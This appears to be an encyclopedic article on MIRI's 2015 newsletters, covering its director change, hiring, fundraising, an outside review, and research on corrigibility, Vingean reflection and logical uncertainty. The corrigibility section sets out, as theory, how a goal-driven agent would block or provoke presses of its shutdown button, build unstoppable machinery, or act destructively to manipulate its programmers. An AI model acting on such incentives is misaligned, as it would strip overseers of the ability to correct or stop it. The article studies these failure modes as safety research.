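# MIRI's 2015 newsletters: its research, staffing and fundraising

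## MIRI and its newsletter in 2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2015 its staff did mathematical research on how to make artificial intelligence safe once it becomes smarter than people. Donations and grants paid for the work. MIRI sent subscribers a short monthly newsletter, which it also posted on its blog. The issues from January 2015 to January 2016 cover a change of director, a series of papers, several new researchers, a summer of workshops and two fundraisers.

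### How MIRI came to do mathematics

MIRI says it was founded in 2000. Until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute, and research was only one of its activities. A third-party chronology, the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, lists an early programming-language project called Flare, which was meant to help create a superhuman AI. From 2006 to 2012 the institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Between 2006 and 2009 its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote several hundred blog essays on rationality, and an online community formed during those years.

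In early 2013, MIRI narrowed its work to research. MIRI (2013) explained in a strategy post that April that it had previously also run rationality training and the Summit. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), took over the training, and Singularity University acquired the Summit. After dozens of hours of planning, and with advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI's leaders decided to put less effort into public outreach and to focus its research on what they then called "Friendly AI" mathematics, the formal groundwork for machine intelligence that people could trust. MIRI also took its new name in these months. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) defended the new name's vagueness on the grounds that researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow.

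In MIRI's 2013 newsletter *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director from 2011 to 2015, gave supporters a practical reason for doing mathematics. He said mathematical results won academic attention much faster than philosophy or technological forecasting had. Within hours of MIRI's posting a draft of its first result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had read and commented on it, which is evidence of attention but not of endorsement. Muehlhauser added that a research institute of this kind had been the goal for roughly a decade.

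A second reason was division of labour. In MIRI's *2014 in review*, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had a comparative advantage in defining open problems and making technical progress on them, while other groups were better placed to do outreach, build coalitions and talk to grantmakers and policymakers. He named the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He acknowledged in a footnote that the real division was messier, since FHI did some technical research and MIRI did some outreach.

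The change did raise output. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined, though the earlier total was small.

MIRI was still tiny. It began 2014 with a list of open problems and one full-time technical researcher, and put most of that year's research effort into attracting people who could work on the problems. Staff wrote a study guide and a technical agenda, which is an overview paper setting out the open problems, with six supporting papers. They also sponsored MIRIx workshops, where local groups work on the same problems. By the time of Muehlhauser's review in March 2015, about 85 people had attended at least one workshop. Muehlhauser put the number of full-time researchers at four. MIRI's later review of 2015 starts the year with three, Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, and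 a fourth joined in March. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million, the same as its figure for FHI. It is one of the few descriptions of MIRI's size from that year that MIRI did not write.

### Puerto Rico, the open letter and Musk's $10 million

Much of the news in the early issues came from outside MIRI. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher and FHI director Nick Bostrom, had brought the risks of smarter-than-human AI to a wide readership. From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI gathered AI researchers from universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers and ethicists, in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economic effects of AI, how and when human-level AI might arrive, law and ethics, and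 the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself could quickly become far more capable than humans.

The organisers admitted no press and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission, so there is little public record of who argued what. No MIRI employee is on the list of speakers, but Yudkowsky sat on the panel for the intelligence-explosion session, alongside Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, after talks by Bostrom, Elon Musk and others. Muehlhauser, Soares and the MIRI researcher Katja Grace appear in the group photograph, and the booklet of biographies, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), has an entry for Fallenstein.

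Shortly after the conference, MIRI's staff concluded that funding for the field was about to improve and decided to prepare for growth, according to their summer blog post *Grants and fundraisers*. Soares wrote in another MIRI blog post that the institute had compiled its technical agenda in preparation for the conference.

The conference led to an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reported that the first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The letter later passed 8,000 signatures. Its web page, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists five MIRI staff among the prominent signatories: Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Grace, Fallenstein and Soares.

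In the *February 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) told subscribers that the letter "cites several MIRI papers". The letter itself has no citations; they are in a longer document attached to it, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted that document and then revised it with comments from many people, including Muehlhauser. A few months later, Soares wrote more precisely that the attached document cited MIRI's agenda extensively.

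The difference matters a little, because thousands of people signed a one-page appeal, while the references appear in a survey of much wider scope. The survey's first pages cover jobs, legal liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and software security. The kind of problem MIRI studies comes up in the part on long-term research, for instance in a passage on verifying systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because it leaves no obvious way to prove formally, within a powerful formal system, that a similar system is accurate.

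Musk's gift followed within days. On 15 January CSER (2015) reported that Musk was providing $10 million for a grants programme open to applicants worldwide. Most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI's own notice, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), appeared a week later. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, a call for proposals came soon afterwards. The money went to FLI, and MIRI had to apply for a share. Muehlhauser included the news in the February issue, with a link for applicants.

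### The newsletter as a document

In 2013 the newsletter was written as a letter, with a greeting from the executive director and several paragraphs of prose, but by 2015 it was mostly a list. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) opened with thanks to donors, listed items under "Research Updates", "News Updates" and "Other Updates", and closed with an invitation to write in with questions. "Other Updates" was for news from outside MIRI, which in that issue was a Stanford programme on the social effects of AI. In March and April the heading became "Other news". *April 2015 newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) used it for job openings at Cambridge and Oxford and a book review in the *Financial Times*.

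Unlike the earlier issues, *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) began with a farewell letter, and it named Soares as the next director. Rob Bensinger took over the newsletter the next month. In *July 2015 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2015) introduced himself as MIRI's outreach coordinator and gave an email address for feedback. His headings were "Research updates", "General updates" and "News and links".

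Stored copies of several issues have lost many of their linked items, leaving some headings empty. For example, the stored copy of MIRI's *November 2015 Newsletter* (2015) has no entries under "Research updates". FLI's full repost of the issue, signed by Bensinger, lists three: a historical report, a post on MIRI's research forum and a paper in a conference volume.

Reposts by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) fill most of the gaps from September onward. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI News* (2015) has highlights of the September issue, including a series of strategy posts that Soares and Bensinger wrote for the summer fundraiser. These highlights supplement the hiring and fundraising news that MIRI (2015) sent out that month. For October, Bensinger's *MIRI News* (2015) includes a research item missing from the stored copy of MIRI's *October 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The Future of Life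 Institute (2015) reposted the December issue in full. It did the same for January 2016 on a page by McCaleb and Bensinger (2016), which opens with a short appeal by the donor Jed McCaleb.

No such reposts cover the first half of the year. The opening items of the March issue come from MIRI (2015), and blog posts from the preceding weeks replace the missing items in April. For May and August, the table below relies on other MIRI posts rather than the text of an issue. The August entry uses the 17 July post in which MIRI (2015) opened its summer fundraiser and Soares's account of the year in *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser*. A blog post shows that MIRI announced something at about that time, but not that the newsletter included it.

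| Issue | Main news about MIRI | Text used |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | End of the winter 2014 matching challenge: $200,000 from more than 80 donors | Muehlhauser, stored copy |
| February | Open letter and its citations of MIRI papers | Muehlhauser, stored copy |
| March | Updates to three research pages; a page and annotated bibliography for the technical agenda; a new mailing list | MIRI, opening items |
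| April | No surviving item about MIRI. Blog posts in March: launch of a public research forum, an introduction to Löb's theorem (a result in logic), an ebook of Yudkowsky's essays | Muehlhauser, stored copy; MIRI blog |
| May | From the blog: Muehlhauser's coming departure; a decision theory conference at Cambridge | MIRI blog |
| June | Muehlhauser's farewell; Soares director from 1 June | Muehlhauser, stored copy |
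| July | Soares's first month; FLI grants; the AI textbook author Stuart Russell as research advisor | Bensinger, stored copy |
| August | From other posts: summer fundraiser in progress | MIRI post; *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* |
| September | Andrew Critch's arrival as a researcher, with two more hires to come; end of the summer fundraiser; plan for a larger office | MIRI, stored copy |
| October | Seminar at UC Berkeley; tax-advantaged giving for Dutch, German and Swiss donors; new approach to logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts one could in principle compute) | MIRI, stored copy; Bensinger, FLI selection |
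| November | Report on the physicist Leó Szilárd and nuclear weapons; short version of the "Reflective Oracles" paper in a conference volume | Bensinger, FLI repost |
| December | Start of the winter fundraiser; Scott Garrabrant's arrival as a researcher; two papers accepted for a workshop | Future of Life Institute repost |
| January 2016 | End of the winter fundraiser; move to a larger office; paper on self-reference in a theorem prover | McCaleb and Bensinger, FLI repost |

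### Checking the newsletter

The newsletter is good evidence of what MIRI announced and when. It came out monthly, so it dates most announcements to within a few weeks, and its writers could not yet reshape their account with hindsight.

The newsletter is poor evidence of whether MIRI's work was good, because Muehlhauser and Bensinger chose the items and wrote for donors and potential donors. An entry for a new paper shows that the paper came out, but not necessarily when the research was done. The "Reflective Oracles" paper, for example, appears among the November 2015 updates, but MIRI's annual review lists it under work from before 2015.

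Plans announced in the newsletter need the same caution, since they may not have been carried out. In September MIRI told readers that it would move to a larger office in the same building in October. The January issue reports that it had moved to an office with CFAR a few floors up, but neither issue gives the date of the move.

The main later check is that annual review, *2015 in review*, by Malo Bourgon, who had by then become MIRI's chief operating officer. MIRI published it in July 2016 and announced it to subscribers in its *August 2016 Newsletter* (2016). Bourgon went through the year's research, hiring, events and fundraising, with lists and totals that no single issue could give, and compared progress in each research area with what MIRI had expected. He also reported what had become of five operational goals from the summer of 2015. The review is therefore most useful for checking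 whether MIRI did what it had planned, which is where the newsletter is weakest. Small differences in the money figures are to be expected, since Bourgon warned that MIRI often makes minor corrections to its contributions data.

MIRI also wrote the annual review, so it isn't an independent check on the newsletter. According to a footnote, Bensinger, who wrote the newsletter, made "substantial contributions" to the review. Bourgon did admit shortfalls, such as limited progress on making AI systems tolerant of their designers' errors, and those admissions are easier to trust than the praise. But MIRI's staff both set the expectations and judged the results. An external review of the research was under way in mid-2016, but its results were not yet out. If the newsletter and the annual review agree on a number, it probably matches MIRI's own records. Their agreement is very weak evidence about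 the quality of the research, which is better judged from the papers themselves.

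## The research papers: corrigibility, Vingean reflection and logical uncertainty

Most of MIRI's technical papers from 2015 addressed problems in its technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They asked how people could build such a system and sorted the open problems into three groups.

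The largest group is highly reliable agent designs, with four topics:

- **Realistic world-models:** how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- **Decision theory:** what makes an action the best one available. This includes working out what would happen if a deterministic program did something that it will not in fact do.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how to reason about facts one has not had time to compute.
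- **Vingean reflection:** how to reason reliably about a successor smarter than oneself.

The main topic under error tolerance is corrigibility. A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or shut it down, and doesn't resist or manipulate them. Value specification covers how a system could learn what people value, since nobody can write out human intentions in full. A system trained on scenes of happy people might wrongly treat mechanical dolls with happy expressions as equally good.

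The six supporting papers cover these topics in more detail. MIRI's blog post *New report* (15 January 2015) introduced the paper on Vingean reflection as the fourth of the six.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately and that few others were studying. They left out program verification, for example, because it already had an active community. They also wanted problems that were specifically relevant to alignment and that people could not safely hand over to an AI system.

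Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting with theory by analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal chess play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers could use the description to understand what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of good reasoning in general. They conceded that work on decision theory and logical uncertainty could look like general AI theory and might help people build intelligent systems of any kind, but they expected it to help most with aligned ones.

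### Corrigibility

Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can usually do more towards the goal if it keeps running. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of FHI looked for a way to remove that incentive. The paper appeared at a workshop in Texas in January 2015.

They studied a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees what they did and takes a second action. It chooses both actions to maximise its expected utility, where a utility function is a rule that gives each possible course of events a score. The programmers have one function, N, for normal work, and another, S, that rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two into a single function U that meets five conditions:

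1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues N.

The obvious approach is to use one utility function, N, for normal work and switch to another, S, for shutdown when somebody presses the button, but this gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If shutdown scores lower than normal work, the agent gains by stopping people from pressing it. If shutdown scores higher, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing enough harm to alarm the programmers.

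Armstrong had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adds a correction term, f, to the shutdown score. In a slightly simplified notation, with *a* for the agent's first action and E for an expected value, the version in the paper is:

U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(*a*), if somebody presses it

f(*a*) = E[N, given no press, after *a*] − E[S, given a press, after *a*]

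As a made-up example, suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is one half. Without a correction, the agent expects 6. If it can block the button by giving up 1, it expects 9, so it blocks the button. The correction adds 10 − 2 = 8 to the value of shutdown, raising it to 10. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 whether or not the programmers press it, while blocking it is worth 9. For the same reason, the agent would lose value by giving up anything to cause a press.

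Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent, before it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, acts exactly like one that pursues N and believes nobody will press the button. This removes the simple incentives to interfere but leads to two failures.

One problem is that the agent will not give up any utility to keep itself easy to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. If the machinery stops on command, normal operation is worth 9.9 and shutdown is worth 2. If nobody can stop the machinery, normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth −100. The correction is 7.9 in the first case and 110 in the second, so whether or not anyone presses the button, the agent scores 9.9 with the safe machinery and 10 with the unsafe machinery, and it builds the unsafe machinery. The correction makes up for the shutdown outcome however bad it is, so condition 4 fails.

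The paper calls the other failure "managing the news." Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 on tails too. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks condition 3. An agent that could not reach its button might commit to acting destructively after bad news, so that people would press the button.

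"Corrigibility" suggests that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical actions might fix the second failure. It offers no such fix for the first, because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique. Even with a good formula, researchers would still have to define a safe shutdown, since an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping work abruptly.

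*Corrigibility* also rejects simply adding penalties for deception. An agent that still had something to gain would look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalty did not cover. The paper argues that a system should not be running that search at all, even if its designers expect the search to fail. It offers no solution, but it shows where one natural proposal does not work.

### Vingean reflection

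An agent that could predict everything its successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's researchers called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent therefore has to trust a smarter successor on general grounds, such as the soundness of its reasoning. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied agents that reason by formal proof and found that even this kind of trust is hard to justify.

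The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

In other words, T can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it can already prove the statement. This blocks trust in a successor as follows:

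1. The agent has a safe default plan. It departs from the plan only if it has a proof in T that some other action is at least as good.
2. It considers rewriting itself as a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. From the successor's source code, the agent can prove that the successor will either follow its own default plan or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
4. To approve the rewrite, the agent must show that such an action really is at least as good. T must therefore prove, for each possible action, that if T proves the action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
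5. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only if it already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the default. The default would then be the worst plan available.

A reliable system will not normally prove anything that absurd, so the agent cannot approve the rewrite, even if it is obviously safe. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle.

Giving T an axiom that its own proofs are always right makes T inconsistent. Applied to the statement "0 = 1", the axiom implies that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

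Too much trust also causes a less technical problem. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox, and a good solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid it too.

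One partial solution uses a series of systems, each strong enough to justify trusting the one before it. An agent that starts with the seventh system can justify only seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares preferred another construction, which allows endless rewrites but covers only certain statements, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world".

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, then at Cambridge, implemented part of this theory in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They built a copy of the logic inside itself and wrote code that produces theorems of the form "if the inner logic proves φ, then φ".

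This does not contradict Gödel, because the outer logic, unlike the inner one, assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach by the usual ways of building sets from smaller sets.

To make the trust repeatable, they used a technique called model polymorphism, which counts how many updates a system must still get through safely. Each new version has one fewer update left to justify, so it can assume one fewer large cardinal, and the same argument works at the next step. The starting assumptions are strong, though set theorists study them.

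In the annual review, Malo Bourgon (2016) called the result a partial solution to both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. He said it allowed an infinite chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, as long as none can put off a task forever.

The paper does not build a self-modifying system, which Fallenstein and Kumar left for later work with an FLI grant. An outside reviewer, quoted by Soares (2016) in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, noted that they had not tried the method on a realistic example and apparently had no working proof checker inside HOL. Soares agreed and reported that the follow-up was going slowly because HOL itself needed development. The attempt did expose practical problems that were not apparent in the theory. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important came from the way HOL handles general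 types.

### Logical uncertainty

Ordinary probability theory deals with uncertainty about the world, such as which machine is inside a closed box. It assumes that someone who knew which machine it was would also know what the machine would do. But real reasoners often know a program's full source code and still cannot tell what it will output, because they have not had time to run it.

One approach is to give every sentence of a formal language a probability. The online guide *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* lists three conditions that make such an assignment, P, coherent:

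- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all sentences φ and ψ.
- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a tautology, a sentence that is true by logic alone.
- P(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction.

Together, these require a reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. If ψ follows from φ, then P(ψ) must be at least as high as P(φ), even if the shortest proof would take longer than the age of the universe. For example, the rules of arithmetic determine every digit of π, including those nobody has computed. For any such digit, a coherent reasoner that is certain of those rules must give the correct value probability 1 and every other value 0, without doing the calculation. A reasoner with limited time cannot do this, and the sensible probability for it to give each value is about 10%.

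MIRI's main advance was to split the problem in two. Bourgon dated this to late 2015 and the very beginning of 2016. One part is to respect known logical relationships. If a program cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of the two outputs should add up to at most 1, even before anyone runs it. The other part is to learn from patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should expect 3 and 8 to appear equally often, even without a proof that they do.

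The researchers found an algorithm for each part, but the two seemed incompatible. Soares later wrote that neither was very interesting alone, and that the surprising part was how badly the simple methods fitted together.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) joined them by treating probabilities as market prices. In this analogy, each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Roughly, the prices are good if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits from them.

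This rule covers both parts. If "the program outputs 3" and "the program outputs 7" each cost 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe at most $1. If the market keeps pricing "the next digit is 3" at 5 cents while 3 turns up a tenth of the time, a trader can keep buying and profit without limit. Prices that no such trader can exploit must eventually be free of both kinds of mistake.

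Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the rule, and proved that its probabilities become coherent in the limit. The algorithm also learns to give more weight to its future beliefs than to its present ones, which is relevant to Vingean reflection. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, adds that the algorithm outpaces the underlying search for proofs.

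The main weakness is that guarantees about the limit provide little assurance about any particular moment. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers made this objection to the earlier algorithm for logical relationships, which could assign certainty to an unproved statement as long as it corrected itself later. Soares replied that MIRI was looking for the basic theory of such reasoning, not trying to write practical algorithms.

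### MIRI's scores and an outside review

Bourgon rated the year's research as follows:

| Area | Expected progress | Progress, by MIRI's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and realistic world-models | Modest | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited |

The low score for error tolerance came despite some effort on corrigibility, which MIRI had made a mid-level priority. The *Corrigibility* paper does not contradict that score, since it reported work from 2014. Bourgon suggested that the problem might be harder than MIRI had thought, or might have to wait for better theories of logical uncertainty.

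Open Philanthropy's outside assessment was much less favourable. In 2016 it examined five results that MIRI had picked as especially noteworthy from the previous 18 months. They were the HOL paper and four pieces of work on logical uncertainty, including the two algorithms and the still unpublished logical induction. Open Philanthropy had two of its four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) review each of the first four results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote external reviews. Daniel Dewey, one of Open Philanthropy's programme officers, spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda.

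The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The HOL paper was the clear exception, and its external reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. Its advisers also doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

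This is the best outside evidence on the quality of the research, but none of the five results concerned corrigibility. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction, from a presentation, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so the external reviewers judged the two algorithms without the result that joined them. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not the work was good. That may be true, but since it would apply to bad work too, the prediction is weak evidence in MIRI's favour.

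In his reply, Soares accepted many of the criticisms. One reviewer had found gaps in a proof in the pattern-learning paper, and the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor supplied the missing steps. Soares also agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not work by proving theorems. But he defended logic as the simplest setting for studying reasoners that lack the time to work everything out.

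He traced most of the disagreement to two questions. He thought it would be very hard to align smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how they reason, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. Neither question depends on whether the proofs are correct, so a technical review could not have settled the dispute.

In comments attached to the reply, Yudkowsky argued for the value of a paper like *Corrigibility*. He said that Armstrong's original idea had "completely failed to work", but that stating the problem clearly was still progress, because later researchers would know not to rely on the obvious answer.

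Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave MIRI $500,000 instead. Its reasons for giving the money included doubt about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the money as its largest grant to date. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years. MIRI ended its agent foundations programme in 2024.

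## A new director, new researchers and workshops

In the spring of 2015 MIRI had four full-time researchers, one of whom was about to become its director. On 6 May Luke Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving for a research job at GiveWell. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, he said he was leaving because of his passion for research, and that GiveWell suited him and did important work. He had been reluctant to leave a research position in 2011, when the board asked him to run MIRI. He promised to keep supporting MIRI with money and advice. He mentioned no disagreements, though he might not have done so in a farewell letter to donors.

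MIRI's winter fundraising post names Muehlhauser's new employer as Open Philanthropy. This is consistent with the other account, which names GiveWell, because Open Philanthropy began as a part of GiveWell, according to an editor's note on *Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction* (2012), a post by GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky.

Muehlhauser and the rest of the board unanimously chose Nate Soares to replace him, and Soares took over on Monday 1 June. Muehlhauser praised Soares's technical ability, commitment, strategic thinking and speed at picking up new skills. Soares had been on the staff for only about a year. He was working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. By his own count in his post *Introductions*, he had since written a dozen papers, half of them as the main author. He had led a robotics team,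 managed two volunteer theatres and co-founded "a startup or two", but had never held a professional leadership role.

Ten days later, Soares answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. Asked what he would do differently as director, he said he personally would think much more about global coordination and working with interested academics, and much less about specific maths problems. He expected MIRI's biggest change to be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He added that Muehlhauser would probably have moved in the same direction once the research team had grown, and that he himself had opportunities Muehlhauser had lacked a year earlier.

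The new director's first priority was to hire researchers. He said MIRI was short of suitable people, not money, though he expected the reverse to be true by the end of the year if hiring went well. Once the first team was growing steadily, he might expand it faster or start a second team with a different approach to alignment.

Soares's promotion made the shortage worse, leaving three researchers: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire. Soares said the team was trying to run workshops, assess promising candidates, attend conferences, do new research, write it up and get it published. Writing was a particular bottleneck, and he expected no more papers in 2015 than in 2014. Bourgon later counted Soares's new job as a non-research role, but Soares kept doing some technical research as director, and in December he hoped to do more. Bourgon also wrote that the transition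 had gone smoothly.

### From three researchers to six

MIRI's various counts of its researchers look inconsistent until one puts them in order:

| 2015 | Change | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| January | Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares already on the team | 3 |
| March | Patrick LaVictoire joins | 4 |
| June | Soares becomes director | 3 |
| August | Jessica Taylor joins | 4 |
| September | Andrew Critch joins | 5 |
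| December | Scott Garrabrant joins | 6 |

Muehlhauser's March count of four full-time researchers included LaVictoire, who had just arrived, and Soares, who had not yet changed jobs. In June, Soares counted three, with a fourth due in August. In September, MIRI introduced Critch as its "fifth research fellow", meaning the fifth on the team at that time. Bourgon wrote in the annual review that the team had doubled from three to six, since four researchers had joined and Soares was no longer counted. These figures are consistent, and the team was no larger in July than in January, so all the net growth came between August and December.

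Critch, a mathematician and former Jane Street trader, had co-founded CFAR, the rationality-training organisation. Taylor's appointment was public by the end of May, when Soares introduced himself to supporters. Before she started, FLI had awarded a grant for a project on learning human preferences that she was to work on with Owain Evans of FHI.

MIRI's research associates had mostly been unpaid collaborators, some much more involved than others. After the summer fundraiser, MIRI made the role a paid one for researchers at other institutions who would spend a significant amount of time on its projects. Bourgon lists seven who made significant contributions: Stuart Armstrong, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar, Kaj Sotala and Garrabrant, before he joined full-time. Muehlhauser had already said in MIRI's 2014 review that MIRI was starting to pay particularly productive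 MIRIx participants for part-time remote research.

MIRI also had three research interns. Kaya Stechly and Rafael Cosman tidied up and combined old results, and Jack Gallagher worked on a project in type theory, a branch of logic that programmers use to check proofs. Bourgon mentions three interns in his list of the year's activities but only two in his summary of the team's growth, either by mistake or because he counted different people.

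Stuart Russell became a research advisor in June and Bart Selman in July. Both were prominent AI scientists who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. They did not join the staff, but MIRI's advisors helped it plan a three-week series of talks in 2016, at which Russell and Selman both spoke.

### How MIRI found people

Muehlhauser described recruitment as a funnel in which MIRI would find people who might be suitable, help them learn the material, and then hire a few. MIRI grew more slowly in 2014 than he wanted, mostly because it had too few staff to start new recruiting projects. It held only one research workshop that year. By early 2015, it had contracted two people to help. James Cook looked after the MIRIx programme, in which he had taken part, and Jesse Galef organised the summer workshops.

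MIRIx was the easiest way to get involved in MIRI's research. MIRI launched the program in May 2014 for mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers who wanted to hold their own workshops. The name echoes TEDx, the independently run version of TED's conferences. Organisers applied to MIRI, which worked out the details with them, gave advice and reimbursed their expenses. A workshop could be as simple as a group of friends reading MIRI's papers together, writing on whiteboards, eating snacks and going out to dinner, or it could spend several days on one research problem (MIRI, 2014). Sometimes a MIRI researcher attended the first meeting, in person or by Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions.

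According to its page for the programme, MIRI funded it to get more people thinking about AI safety and to find researchers it could invite to its own workshops and eventually hire. In March 2015 the programme had 14 active groups around the world.

MIRI then held six summer workshops, which introduced researchers to open problems in alignment. It invited promising applicants and people who had done well in MIRIx groups, and by March about 25 had confirmed that they were interested and available. In July CFAR also ran a three-week MIRI Summer Fellows programme to help mathematicians and computer scientists learn to contribute to the research.

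At the first workshop of 2015, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about the lengths of proofs and how to reason about actions an agent does not take. The participants and others later revised it, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both the original and the revised version were false. This work let MIRI see how two possible recruits approached one of its own problems.

MIRI also reached academics through events with universities. In May it co-organised a conference at Cambridge on self-prediction in decision theory and AI, where Soares, LaVictoire and Fallenstein gave talks. In the autumn Critch and Benson-Tilsen ran a ten-week seminar at UC Berkeley, which MIRI described as a way to involve more researchers in mathematics, logic and the methodology of science.

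MIRI sponsored SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically gifted high-school students. The camp did not teach MIRI's research, and most students were years away from a job. Muehlhauser reported that at least one former student had shown serious interest in working at MIRI.

The six research retreats were mainly for MIRI's own researchers to work on open problems together. MIRI tried several formats during the year before starting to settle on one.

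People who could not travel could take part through the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for technical discussion of the problems in MIRI's agenda and similar ones. MIRI opened it to the public in March 2015, after its researchers had used it privately for several months. Contributors could post partial results without waiting to finish a paper. LaVictoire wrote the welcome post, and his introduction to Löb's theorem was the first of several publications that grew out of material on the forum. MIRI's researchers and collaborators made 139 top-level posts in 2015.

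### What came of the events

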